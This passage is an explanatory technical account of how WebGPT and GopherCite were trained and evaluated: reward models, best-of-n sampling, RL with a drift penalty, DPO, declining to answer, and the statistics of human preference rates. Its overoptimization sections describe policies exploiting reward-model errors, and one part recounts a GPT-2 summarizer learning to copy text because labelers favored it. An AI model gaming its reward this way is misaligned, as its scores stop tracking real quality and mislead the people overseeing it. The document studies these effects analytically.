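Liu and colleagues worry that a single reward can systematically favor majority groups. In the example it favored the minority, but Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which it favors the majority. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. The comparisons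 don't record how much each person gains or loses, so training can't take it into account. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal that labelers applied different standards.

Liu and colleagues see the central problem as deciding whether the reward model should estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a particular group or person, or some compromise. In factual question answering, the choice depends on the kind of disagreement. If two labelers disagree about whether a passage contains a date, one of them is wrong, so averaging their views makes little sense. But if they disagree about whether a missing detail matters more than an unsupported one, both may be right by their own standards. The Bradley-Terry model treats both kinds of disagreement the same way.

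Separating different types of labelers afterwards is difficult. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices. Knowing who made each comparison would help, but the data that Nakano and colleagues released contain only the questions, quotes, answers and preference scores.

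## How the reward score is used to improve answers

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them, so developers need a way to use its scores to improve answers. Nakano and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to update the policy, and best-of-n, which samples several answers from the policy and selects the one with the highest score.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

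WebGPT's reinforcement learning started from the behavior-cloned model. In each episode, the model took a question, browsed, and wrote an answer, which the reward model scored. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the actions and words that had led to high scores.

The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, and its scores may be wrong for other kinds. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model. As Liu and colleagues formulate it, training looks for the policy that maximizes

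$$\operatorname{average}_{x}\Bigl[\operatorname{average}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

The drift $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the new policy generates. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy always gave one particular answer, and the starting model gave that answer one time in 20, the divergence would be $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats.

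The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model writes each of the two answers from the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.5, half the time, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 67% of the time with $\tau = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with the weaker penalty of $\tau = 0.1$. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy almost always choose an answer that scores only slightly higher, which helps only if that answer is actually better.

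For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. They set the drift penalty's coefficient to 0.02 and stopped training the 175-billion-parameter model after 18 rounds, when it had drifted by about 12 nats per episode. The penalty was then only about a quarter of a point of reward (0.02 × 12), so stopping training probably limited the drift more than the penalty did. They chose the stopping point by having people judge models that had drifted by different amounts.

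GopherCite's reinforcement learning used a different algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C). The network predicts the reward as it writes, and training reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. Menick and colleagues added a drift penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-reward answer. They also deducted points for faults that software can detect without a reward model, such as an empty quotation, a quotation that did not match the source, or a title that belonged to none of the documents.

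### How far best-of-n drifts

With best-of-64, WebGPT browses and answers the same question 64 times, then returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training, but it takes 64 times as much computing per question.

The answers that users see still drift from those of the starting model, because low-scoring ones rarely get through. To measure this, rank all the answers the model could give by their scores, and let $u$ be the share of its answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is then

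$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} ,$$

which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. If a model can give just two answers and gives each half the time, the drift is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, even when the best of a million attempts is chosen. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which is normally true of whole paragraphs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound.

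WebGPT's reinforcement learning thus drifted almost four times as far as best-of-64. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 440,000 attempts per question to drift by 12 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs much more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement, so WebGPT's larger drift does not mean that its reward score rose four times as much. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A policy can change its phrasing a lot without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

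### What each method achieved for WebGPT

People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the behavior-cloned model 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to those same single answers 58% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model brought little benefit over best-of-n alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the models they evaluated, including the best-of-64 model behind the 56% result.

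The 68% preference rate is much lower than expected from the reward model's scores. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of n answers outscores a fresh answer from the same model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 98.5% for n = 64. Labelers often disagree, which explains part of the gap. The rest must come from differences between what the reward model scores highly and what people like.

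Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning:

- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computing.
- The web is unpredictable. One attempt at the crow question might find only a page about birds that bring gifts, while another finds instructions for training them. Best-of-n can choose between them after seeing what each attempt found.
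- Most of the reward model's training data came from behavior-cloned and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been more reliable for their answers than for those of a reinforcement-learning policy.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings that need tuning, and best-of-n has almost none.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n may have worked less well than hoped because both methods rely on the same reward model and so share its errors. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n with less variety to choose from.

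The comparison also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the behavior-cloned model. When they adjusted its training length and the randomness of its output, much of reinforcement learning's original advantage disappeared. A study with a poorly tuned starting model could easily overstate what reinforcement learning adds.

The two methods also use computing at different times. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it during training, but afterwards the model only has to generate one answer per question. Nakano and colleagues found reinforcement learning somewhat useful when little computing was available for each question. When more was available, it was worth using some best-of-n but not too much, because the same computing could also run a larger model. They settled on 4 attempts for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

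### GopherCite's mixed results

Menick and colleagues made a similar comparison for GopherCite. Their starting model had learned by imitating answers that labelers had approved. The table gives the percentage of answers that labelers judged both supported and plausible:

| Method | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
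| Starting model with best-of-64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8 (n = 64) | 66.9 (n = 16) |

As with WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped when the system gave one answer, but selecting from many answers helped more. On the short questions, combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 was also no better than using best-of-64 alone. But on the ELI5 questions, the combination did better than best-of-n alone at every number of attempts that Menick and colleagues tried.

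They offer two possible explanations for the poor result on short questions. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the variety of answers, as Nakano and colleagues also suspected. Training also used four ELI5 questions for every short one, because the researchers prioritized longer explanations.

The last two rows differ by 5.2 and 9.0 points, but neither difference is large compared with the uncertainty, since each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. Menick and colleagues also chose the number of attempts partly from results on these same questions, which slightly inflates the best figures. When labelers compared the ELI5 answers with Reddit's, the advantage of reinforcement learning almost disappeared. The preference rate was 42.9% with reinforcement learning and 41.7% without it, using best-of-64 in both cases. The evidence that reinforcement learning improves on best-of-n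 alone for long questions is therefore fairly weak.

### Predicting the quality of best-of-n answers

Choosing n by human comparison would be expensive, since each value would need its own set of judgments. The score used to pick the winners can't replace those judgments, because it always rises with n. It also tends to be too high for the winners, since an answer can win by being overrated. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers picked by the original model.

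The obvious way to estimate the average score for best-of-64 is to generate 64 answers, score the winner and repeat. This takes 64 answers for every measurement. A more economical way is to generate $N$ answers once and average over every possible group of n among them. No simulation is necessary. Sort the answers by their original score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position $i$ wins a group when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so its weight in the average is

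$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} .$$

With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest answer never wins. The second-lowest wins one pair, the third wins two, and the top answer wins three. With some invented validation scores, this gives:

| Position by original score | Weight for n = 2 | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second-lowest | 1/6 | 0.4 |
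| Third | 2/6 | 1.0 |
| Top | 3/6 | 0.7 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is (0.4 + 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7)/6 = 0.75. The same four answers give estimates of 0.55 for a single answer, 0.78 for best-of-3 and 0.70 for best-of-4. The last estimate drops because the original model and the validation model give their highest scores to different answers. With real data, the researchers average over many questions so that a single odd answer has little effect.

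For WebGPT, these estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic for much larger n, because the selected answers would eventually exploit errors that both reward models share. The validation model was also less reliable for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Overoptimization

The drop from best-of-3 to best-of-4 in the invented example is a small case of overoptimization. Measuring overoptimization properly requires many judgments at many levels of optimization, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

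At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it leveled off and dropped while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) .$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and have to be fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

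Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more optimization before the gold score dropped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. WebGPT's reward model was trained on 16,000. Larger policies did not overoptimize noticeably sooner than smaller ones. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. This result fits the small role the penalty seems to have played in WebGPT.

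Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the drop in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the proxy score is true quality and half is noise, so more optimization doesn't make answers worse. For the gold score to drop, the proxy's errors must differ from this noise, for instance by being especially large for the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds.

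The experiment also gives a reason not to generalize from WebGPT's comparison of reinforcement learning and best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. However, their gold model was a language model of the same family as the proxies and labeled every pair without noise, and the prompts were general instructions rather than factual questions. The shapes of the curves may carry over to human judgments of factual answers, but the exact values probably don't.

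In the GopherCite study, the reward model chose the reinforcement-learning model's best answer from several attempts. On ELI5 questions, human labelers found a smaller share of the chosen answers plausible as the number of attempts increased. This may be because the model had already been trained against the same reward model.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each question makes a fraction $p$ of all possible answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ nats, they prove that no method can improve the average quality by more than

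$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

The limit depends on the smaller of the drift and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $\ln M$. Allowing more drift than the comparisons can support brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. More comparisons help, but very slowly, since doubling them from 16,000 to 32,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 3.5%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of people. They used up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 varied prompts. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and a method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

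The theorem allows a rough check on WebGPT. Even if every comparison were relevant to every question ($p = 1$), 16,000 comparisons would support a drift of at most about 10.4 nats. In practice, a comparison of answers about crows has little relevance to a question about car engines, so the limit should be much lower. WebGPT's reinforcement learning drifted about 12 nats, more than even the 10.4-nat limit, while best-of-64 drifted only 3.2. This fits Nakano and colleagues' suspicion that reinforcement learning overoptimized their reward model more easily. The check is only suggestive, because real answers don't match the theorem's assumptions and part of the drift may have been unrelated to the reward.

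### Declining to answer

When even the best of 64 answers has a low score, the system may do better to give none. Menick and colleagues set a score threshold below which GopherCite replies "I don't know". The threshold requires no retraining, and operators can raise or lower it.

When GopherCite attempted about 70% of the short factual questions, the share of its answers that were both supported and plausible rose from 80% to 90%. On the ELI5 questions, it rose from 67% to 80%, also at about 70% attempted. The reward score worked better for choosing which questions to attempt than the probability the model assigned to its answer. With a threshold on the reward score, GopherCite did better on the short questions than the human-written reference answers, 83.5% of which were both supported and plausible. But these references covered every question, and people would presumably also do better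 if they could skip the hard ones.

The threshold also removes good answers. GopherCite declined about 35 of the 115 short questions. Based on the percentages, roughly 20 of the withheld answers would have been good and 15 bad. On the 121 ELI5 questions, it withheld about 13 good answers and 23 bad ones, which is a better trade. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than none. For a casual question about strawberries, many people would probably rather risk a bad answer than get none.

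### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, so one can also work backwards from the policy to the reward:

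$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \ln Z(x) .$$

The term $Z(x)$ comes from the rescaling and is very hard to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a question, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. If the labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

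$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\tau \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) .$$

This is the reward model's loss, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training reduces it by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely as under the starting model and the other becomes half as likely, the policy implies that 80% of labelers would prefer the first answer when $\tau = 1$, but only 53% when $\tau = 0.1$. A small $\tau$ therefore lets the policy move far from the starting model before it matches the labelers' preferences, as a weak penalty does in reinforcement learning.

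DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training, but it still depends on the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about labelers. Without a separate reward model, it is also harder to decide which questions to decline. One can calculate an implied reward from the policy's probabilities and use it to rank answers to the same question, but the missing $Z(x)$ differs between questions, so a single threshold for all of them has no clear meaning.

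Direct preference optimization (DPO) is also harder to apply to a system like WebGPT, because the DPO loss depends on the probability of everything the policy did to produce an answer, including its searches and clicks. WebGPT's released comparisons leave out the browsing, so DPO could use them only to improve the final writing step.

Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Penalizing long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

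### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Published research still uses both DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' 2026 review describes PPO as still an important baseline in open-source training, despite its computing demands and sensitivity to errors in the reward model. They prefer a separate reward model when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences may be wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well. Some newer methods are designed to depend less on any one assumption. DRPO (2025), for example, gives consistent estimates if either its model of preferences or its model of the starting policy is correct.

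Best-of-n is also still used, partly to produce training data. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on answers selected by best-of-n, and several papers from 2024 and 2025 describe training a model to imitate best-of-n with only one attempt per question. Liu and colleagues also review methods in which a model replaces the labeler and others in which software checks whether an answer is correct. Their review covers published methods, which may differ from those the largest developers use in their products.

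## How a preference rate against human-written answers is measured

WebGPT's reward model learned mostly from comparisons between two models' answers. To compare the system with people, Nakano and colleagues ran two further tests, one against answers written by their own demonstrators and one against answers from Reddit. Both used the best-of-64 model and questions from the ELI5 test set.

### WebGPT against its demonstrators and against Reddit

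In the first test, the model and a demonstrator answered the same questions with the same browser, and both supplied references. Labelers followed the seven-step procedure they used for training comparisons, and preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider this a fair test because demonstrators and labelers had very similar instructions, so the demonstrators knew what counted as a good answer.

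Although the questions were new to the model, it still had an advantage over the human demonstrators. Its reward model had learned from comparisons made under the same rules, presumably by many of the same contractors, and best-of-64 sampling used that reward model to select answers they were likely to favor. A demonstrator wrote one answer without seeing a reward model score.

In a second test, Nakano and colleagues compared the model's answers with answers from Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, and that citations would reveal which answer was the model's, since Reddit answers rarely have any. They therefore removed the citations and hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. These labelers judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person who asked.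 They preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

The labelers' instructions were about a page long. Labelers were not to click any links. If the right answer depended on the date, they were to accept any answer that had been true in the past ten years. For example, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to who the US president is. This rule kept old Reddit answers from losing just because of their age.

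Nakano and colleagues trust the 56% result more than the 69% one for four reasons. The first is that fact-checking is much easier when both answers include references.

The second consideration is objectivity. Detailed instructions make labelers' choices more consistent and easier to interpret, whereas with minimal instructions nobody knows which criteria they applied. But detailed instructions impose the researchers' own criteria, so the first test won't show whether ordinary readers care less about unsupported sentences than OpenAI does.

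The third reason is blinding, which means hiding the source of each answer from labelers. Even without citations, WebGPT's style differs from that of Reddit users, so a labeler could often guess the source. Some Reddit answers also contained links, and labelers who couldn't follow them may have marked those answers down. WebGPT learned to write from its demonstrators, so its answers are much harder to tell apart from theirs. Asking labelers to guess which answer came from the model would test the blinding directly.

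The last reason is the purpose of the answers. People go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, and Nakano and colleagues did not want labelers to judge answers on originality or simplicity. Many ELI5 questions also get only a few low-effort replies, such as the podcast recommendation in the example about bad words.

These are good reasons not to read the 69% as a win over people who were trying their best. The two tests also measure different things. The first measures whether the model researches and writes as well as a paid non-specialist with the same tools. The second measures whether a reader without sources prefers the model's answer to the forum's, which is closer to what a user of such a system would want to know.

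### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Other researchers have also compared their systems with human-written answers:

| System | Human-written answer | Labelers | Evidence they saw | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Demonstrator's | Contractors with detailed instructions | References for both answers | 56% |
| WebGPT | Highest-voted on Reddit | New contractors with minimal instructions | None | 69% |
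| GopherCite | Reference answer from Natural Questions | Pool chosen for agreement with the researchers | A passage for both answers | 49.5% |
| GopherCite | Highest-voted on Reddit, only if it had a link | New labelers who passed a short quiz | Quotation or link in the text | 42.9% |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | Longest on Reddit | Volunteers, mostly computer science students | None | 23% |

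The rates in the last column depend on the human answers and labelers each study used, so they don't reliably rank the systems. Nakano and colleagues use them this way to some extent when they call WebGPT's 69% a substantial improvement over the older system's 23%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to a lead of 0.80 points over Reddit and a deficit of 1.20, so WebGPT should beat the older system 88% of the time if both faced the same human answers and the same kind of labeler. But Krishna and colleagues, who tested the older system, used the longest of about a dozen Reddit answers per question, and their volunteers mainly judged which answer was more relevant. The 46-point gap is so large that WebGPT was almost certainly better, but it doesn't reliably measure how much better.

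The difference between WebGPT's 69% and GopherCite's 42.9% is much harder to interpret. Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, because they wanted human answers with evidence. They also dropped questions with very long or very short top answers, and those for which a search led back to the forum. They say this made the questions better posed and the human answers better than average. GopherCite was therefore compared with stronger human answers, but on easier questions, and one can't tell from the preference rate which effect was larger.

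The two studies also presented their models' answers differently. Menick and colleagues merged GopherCite's claim and quotation into a single text, using a template chosen at random from several, so that it would resemble a Reddit post with a source. The WebGPT study removed all sources from its model's answers.

On Natural Questions, GopherCite's answers were compared with a short human answer, usually accompanied by a paragraph from Wikipedia. The dataset used the 2018 version of Wikipedia, while GopherCite could search the current web. If the answer to a question had changed since 2018, GopherCite could win by being up to date, or lose if the labeler trusted the older passage. Menick and colleagues warn that their preference rates are not comparable with WebGPT's.

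Systems can be ranked by preference rate when the same labelers compare them with the same human answers. On Natural Questions, FiD-DPR, an earlier system that retrieves passages from Wikipedia, had a preference rate of 27.7% against the reference answers. GopherCite reached 49.5% with best-of-64 alone and 44.1% with reinforcement learning followed by best-of-64. GopherCite's lead over FiD-DPR is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between the two GopherCite results could easily be chance.

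### What ties can hide

Write $w$ for the share of comparisons that the model wins and $t$ for the share of ties. The preference rate is

$$p = w + \tfrac{t}{2} .$$

If ties count as half a win, a rate of 56% could mean that the model won 56 comparisons out of 100 and lost 44. It could also mean that the model won 12 and tied 88, so that nobody preferred the demonstrator's answer. The choice of writer matters on every question in the first case, but on only 12 in the second. Nakano and colleagues give only the combined figure.

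Krishna and colleagues published wins, losses and ties separately, for two versions of their system that differ in how randomly the model chooses its words. The less random version won 29 comparisons, lost 138 and tied 36. The more random one won 49, lost 203 and tied 31. Which version looks better depends on what one does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Less random version | More random version |
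|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Left out | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| A full win | 32.0% | 28.3% |

The differences between the versions are small enough to be due to chance, but the same thing could happen with larger differences. Anyone comparing rates from two papers should first check that both treat ties the same way.

A tie can also mean different things. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers reported that both answers were very good in some pairs and very poor in others. In GopherCite's results, either kind of tie counted as half a point, so a system could match people on a set of questions that neither can answer.

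### How uncertain the 56% figure is

In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 56% is a lead of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24 points. Best-of-64 had a much larger lead, 0.75 points, over a single answer from the behavior-cloned model. The difference suggests that labelers would have preferred a single answer from that model to the demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. If so, the reward model and the extra attempts raised the preference rate from about 37% to 56%, which fits Nakano and colleagues' view that human feedback was essential.

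How narrow the win was depends on the number of comparisons, which Nakano and colleagues do not give. The error bars in their chart show one standard error on either side. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ independent comparisons without ties, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

One standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is almost twice as wide as the bars. For a measured rate of 56%, it would be:

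| Comparisons | 95% interval | Hours to write and judge the human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% to 66% | 42 |
| 300 | 50.4% to 61.6% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 52.9% to 59.1% | 417 |

The last column assumes one new demonstration per comparison, at WebGPT's averages of 15 minutes to write an answer and 10 minutes to compare two. Excluding 50% from the interval takes about 263 comparisons, or equivalently an error bar of at most about 3 points each way on the 56% result. Even with 300 comparisons, the lead could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.47 points, or from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

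*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives a hint about the number of comparisons behind the 56%. It analyzed 637 comparisons, shared by the WebGPT team, between human answers and model answers from three set-ups. If these were the three sizes of WebGPT, in equal shares, the largest model would have about 212 comparisons, and the interval would run from 49% to 63%. It is unclear whether the 56% comes from these comparisons. Across all 637, labelers preferred the human answer 61% of the time, so the favorable result did not hold for WebGPT's models in general.

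Ties make the interval slightly narrower, because a tie counts as half a win, and a half is never far from the average. The quantity under the square root becomes $\bigl(p(1-p) - t/4\bigr)/n$. With 40% ties and 100 comparisons, the interval for 56% shrinks from 46–66% to about 48–64%.

Repeated questions work in the other direction. Suppose that 300 comparisons cover only 100 questions, with three labelers on each. If the model's answer to one question is poor, all three will probably notice, so the second and third judgments add less information than the first. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When each side wins about half of the comparisons, this corresponds to a correlation of $\rho = 2 \times 0.73 - 1 = 0.46$ between two labelers' choices. With $m$ labelers per question, the variance grows by a factor of

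$$1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

which is 1.92 here. The 300 comparisons are worth only about 156 independent ones, and the interval widens from 50.4–61.6% to about 48–64%. A narrow win is no longer distinguishable from a draw.

Having the same labelers make many comparisons causes a similar problem. Suppose ten labelers each make 30 comparisons on separate questions, and their personal preference rates for the model have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The interval for the wider population of such labelers is again about 48–64%. More comparisons by the same ten people could not narrow it below about 6 points each way, because differences between the labelers alone contribute that much. Narrowing it further would require more labelers. This matters for WebGPT because five contractors supplied about half of its data, although their share of the test comparisons may have been different.

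Menick and colleagues report 90% intervals, which are narrower than 95% intervals but wider than WebGPT's bars. At 95%, the intervals for GopherCite's preference rate are about 40–59% against the Natural Questions answers and 34–52% against the Reddit answers. They conclude that GopherCite fell slightly short of the human answers. That is the best single estimate, but both results are also compatible with equality or a fairly clear loss.

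### How good the human answers were

However precisely it is measured, a preference rate depends on the human answers used for comparison. WebGPT's demonstrators took about 15 minutes per question to search, read, select quotations and write. They were mostly graduates, but there is no reason to think that the person who answered the question about crows had any particular knowledge of birds.

A few careless demonstrations could account for the whole lead. Suppose the model wins 50% of comparisons against careful answers and 80% against rushed or confused ones. If one demonstration in five is rushed or confused, the overall rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. The model would then be more consistent than its demonstrators but no better than a careful one. To test this, researchers could give demonstrators more time, or have several people answer each question and someone else pick the best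 answer. The second option would also be a closer match for a model that gets 64 attempts.

Reddit votes are an unreliable guide to answer quality. When Xu and colleagues asked experts to compare a highly upvoted answer with one that had fewer votes, the experts preferred the highly upvoted one 62.4% of the time on average. The rate was 80% for history questions but only 40% for technology questions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a system preferred to the highly upvoted answers half the time would be preferred to the less upvoted ones about 62% of the time. The choice of Reddit answer for comparison can therefore change the preference rate by more than WebGPT's lead over its demonstrators.

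Labelers may also prefer another answer to a good human-written one for reasons the researchers never intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each main model. In each comparison, labelers chose the best of four summaries. The researchers told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying.

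The model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in the human reference summaries. Labelers strongly preferred its summaries to the human ones, on both the articles and the posts. They also strongly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries, and even preferred those three sentences to the trained model's summaries.

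Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones more often than not, but they also preferred summaries made of sentences copied from the source text. The researchers read the human summaries themselves and disagreed with the labelers, finding the summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attribute the labelers' preference to a desire to work quickly, since a copied sentence is very quick to check.

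WebGPT's labelers followed a much more careful procedure and were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. But their task also rewarded text that was easy to check against a source, and the model's answer about bad words followed its source almost word for word in places. A simple control would have been to include answers made only of the quoted passages. If labelers had also preferred those to the demonstrators' answers, the 56% would be weak evidence of the quality of WebGPT's writing.

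### Experts as judges

Xu and colleagues kept Reddit as the source of human answers but changed the judges, hiring 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and relevant experience, such as teaching. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, without a browser, for a long answer with examples and references where necessary. They used questions from the second half of 2021, after the model's training data ended, so that it could not have memorized the replies.

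Experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair. They had to choose one answer, with no option to call a tie, though they could mark the choice as difficult. They also explained their choice in a paragraph, but they did not score accuracy separately. Their preferences varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Experts | Judgments | Preferred GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 90% |
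| Law | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 65% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Biology | 3 | 30 | 53.3% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| History | 3 | 45 | 24.4% |

Xu and colleagues report an average of 61.8%, which gives each field equal weight. The experts chose GPT-3's answer in 78 of 145 judgments, so weighting every judgment equally gives 54%. The difference comes mostly from history, which had the most experts and the most questions, and also the longest and most complex ones. Neither average is more correct. With only 75 questions, the margin of error is around 11 points each way, so 54% is within the margin of an even split and 61.8% is just outside it.

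The figure for law comes from one expert's judgments of ten pairs of answers. In fields with several experts, the experts often disagreed, and they agreed less when comparing a human answer with a model answer than when comparing two human answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each expert valued rather than to carelessness.

In these results, a model with no web access was competitive with popular Reddit answers, even when experts judged. WebGPT's 69% preference rate against Reddit answers is therefore weak evidence that browsing or references improved its answers. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative on this question because they could browse too.

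### Experts as writers

A more demanding test has specialists write the human answers as well. In *OpenScholar* (2024), Asai, He and colleagues describe a system that answers research questions from a large collection of scientific papers. Scientists wrote the human answers and judged the comparisons. They preferred the answers of a small, 8-billion-parameter version to the expert-written ones 51% of the time. The rate was 70% when the same method used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the answers, and 32% for GPT-4o without the method. All three rates are measured against expert-written answers, so they can reasonably be ranked, unlike the rates for WebGPT and GopherCite. The researchers also scored correctness and citation accuracy separately.

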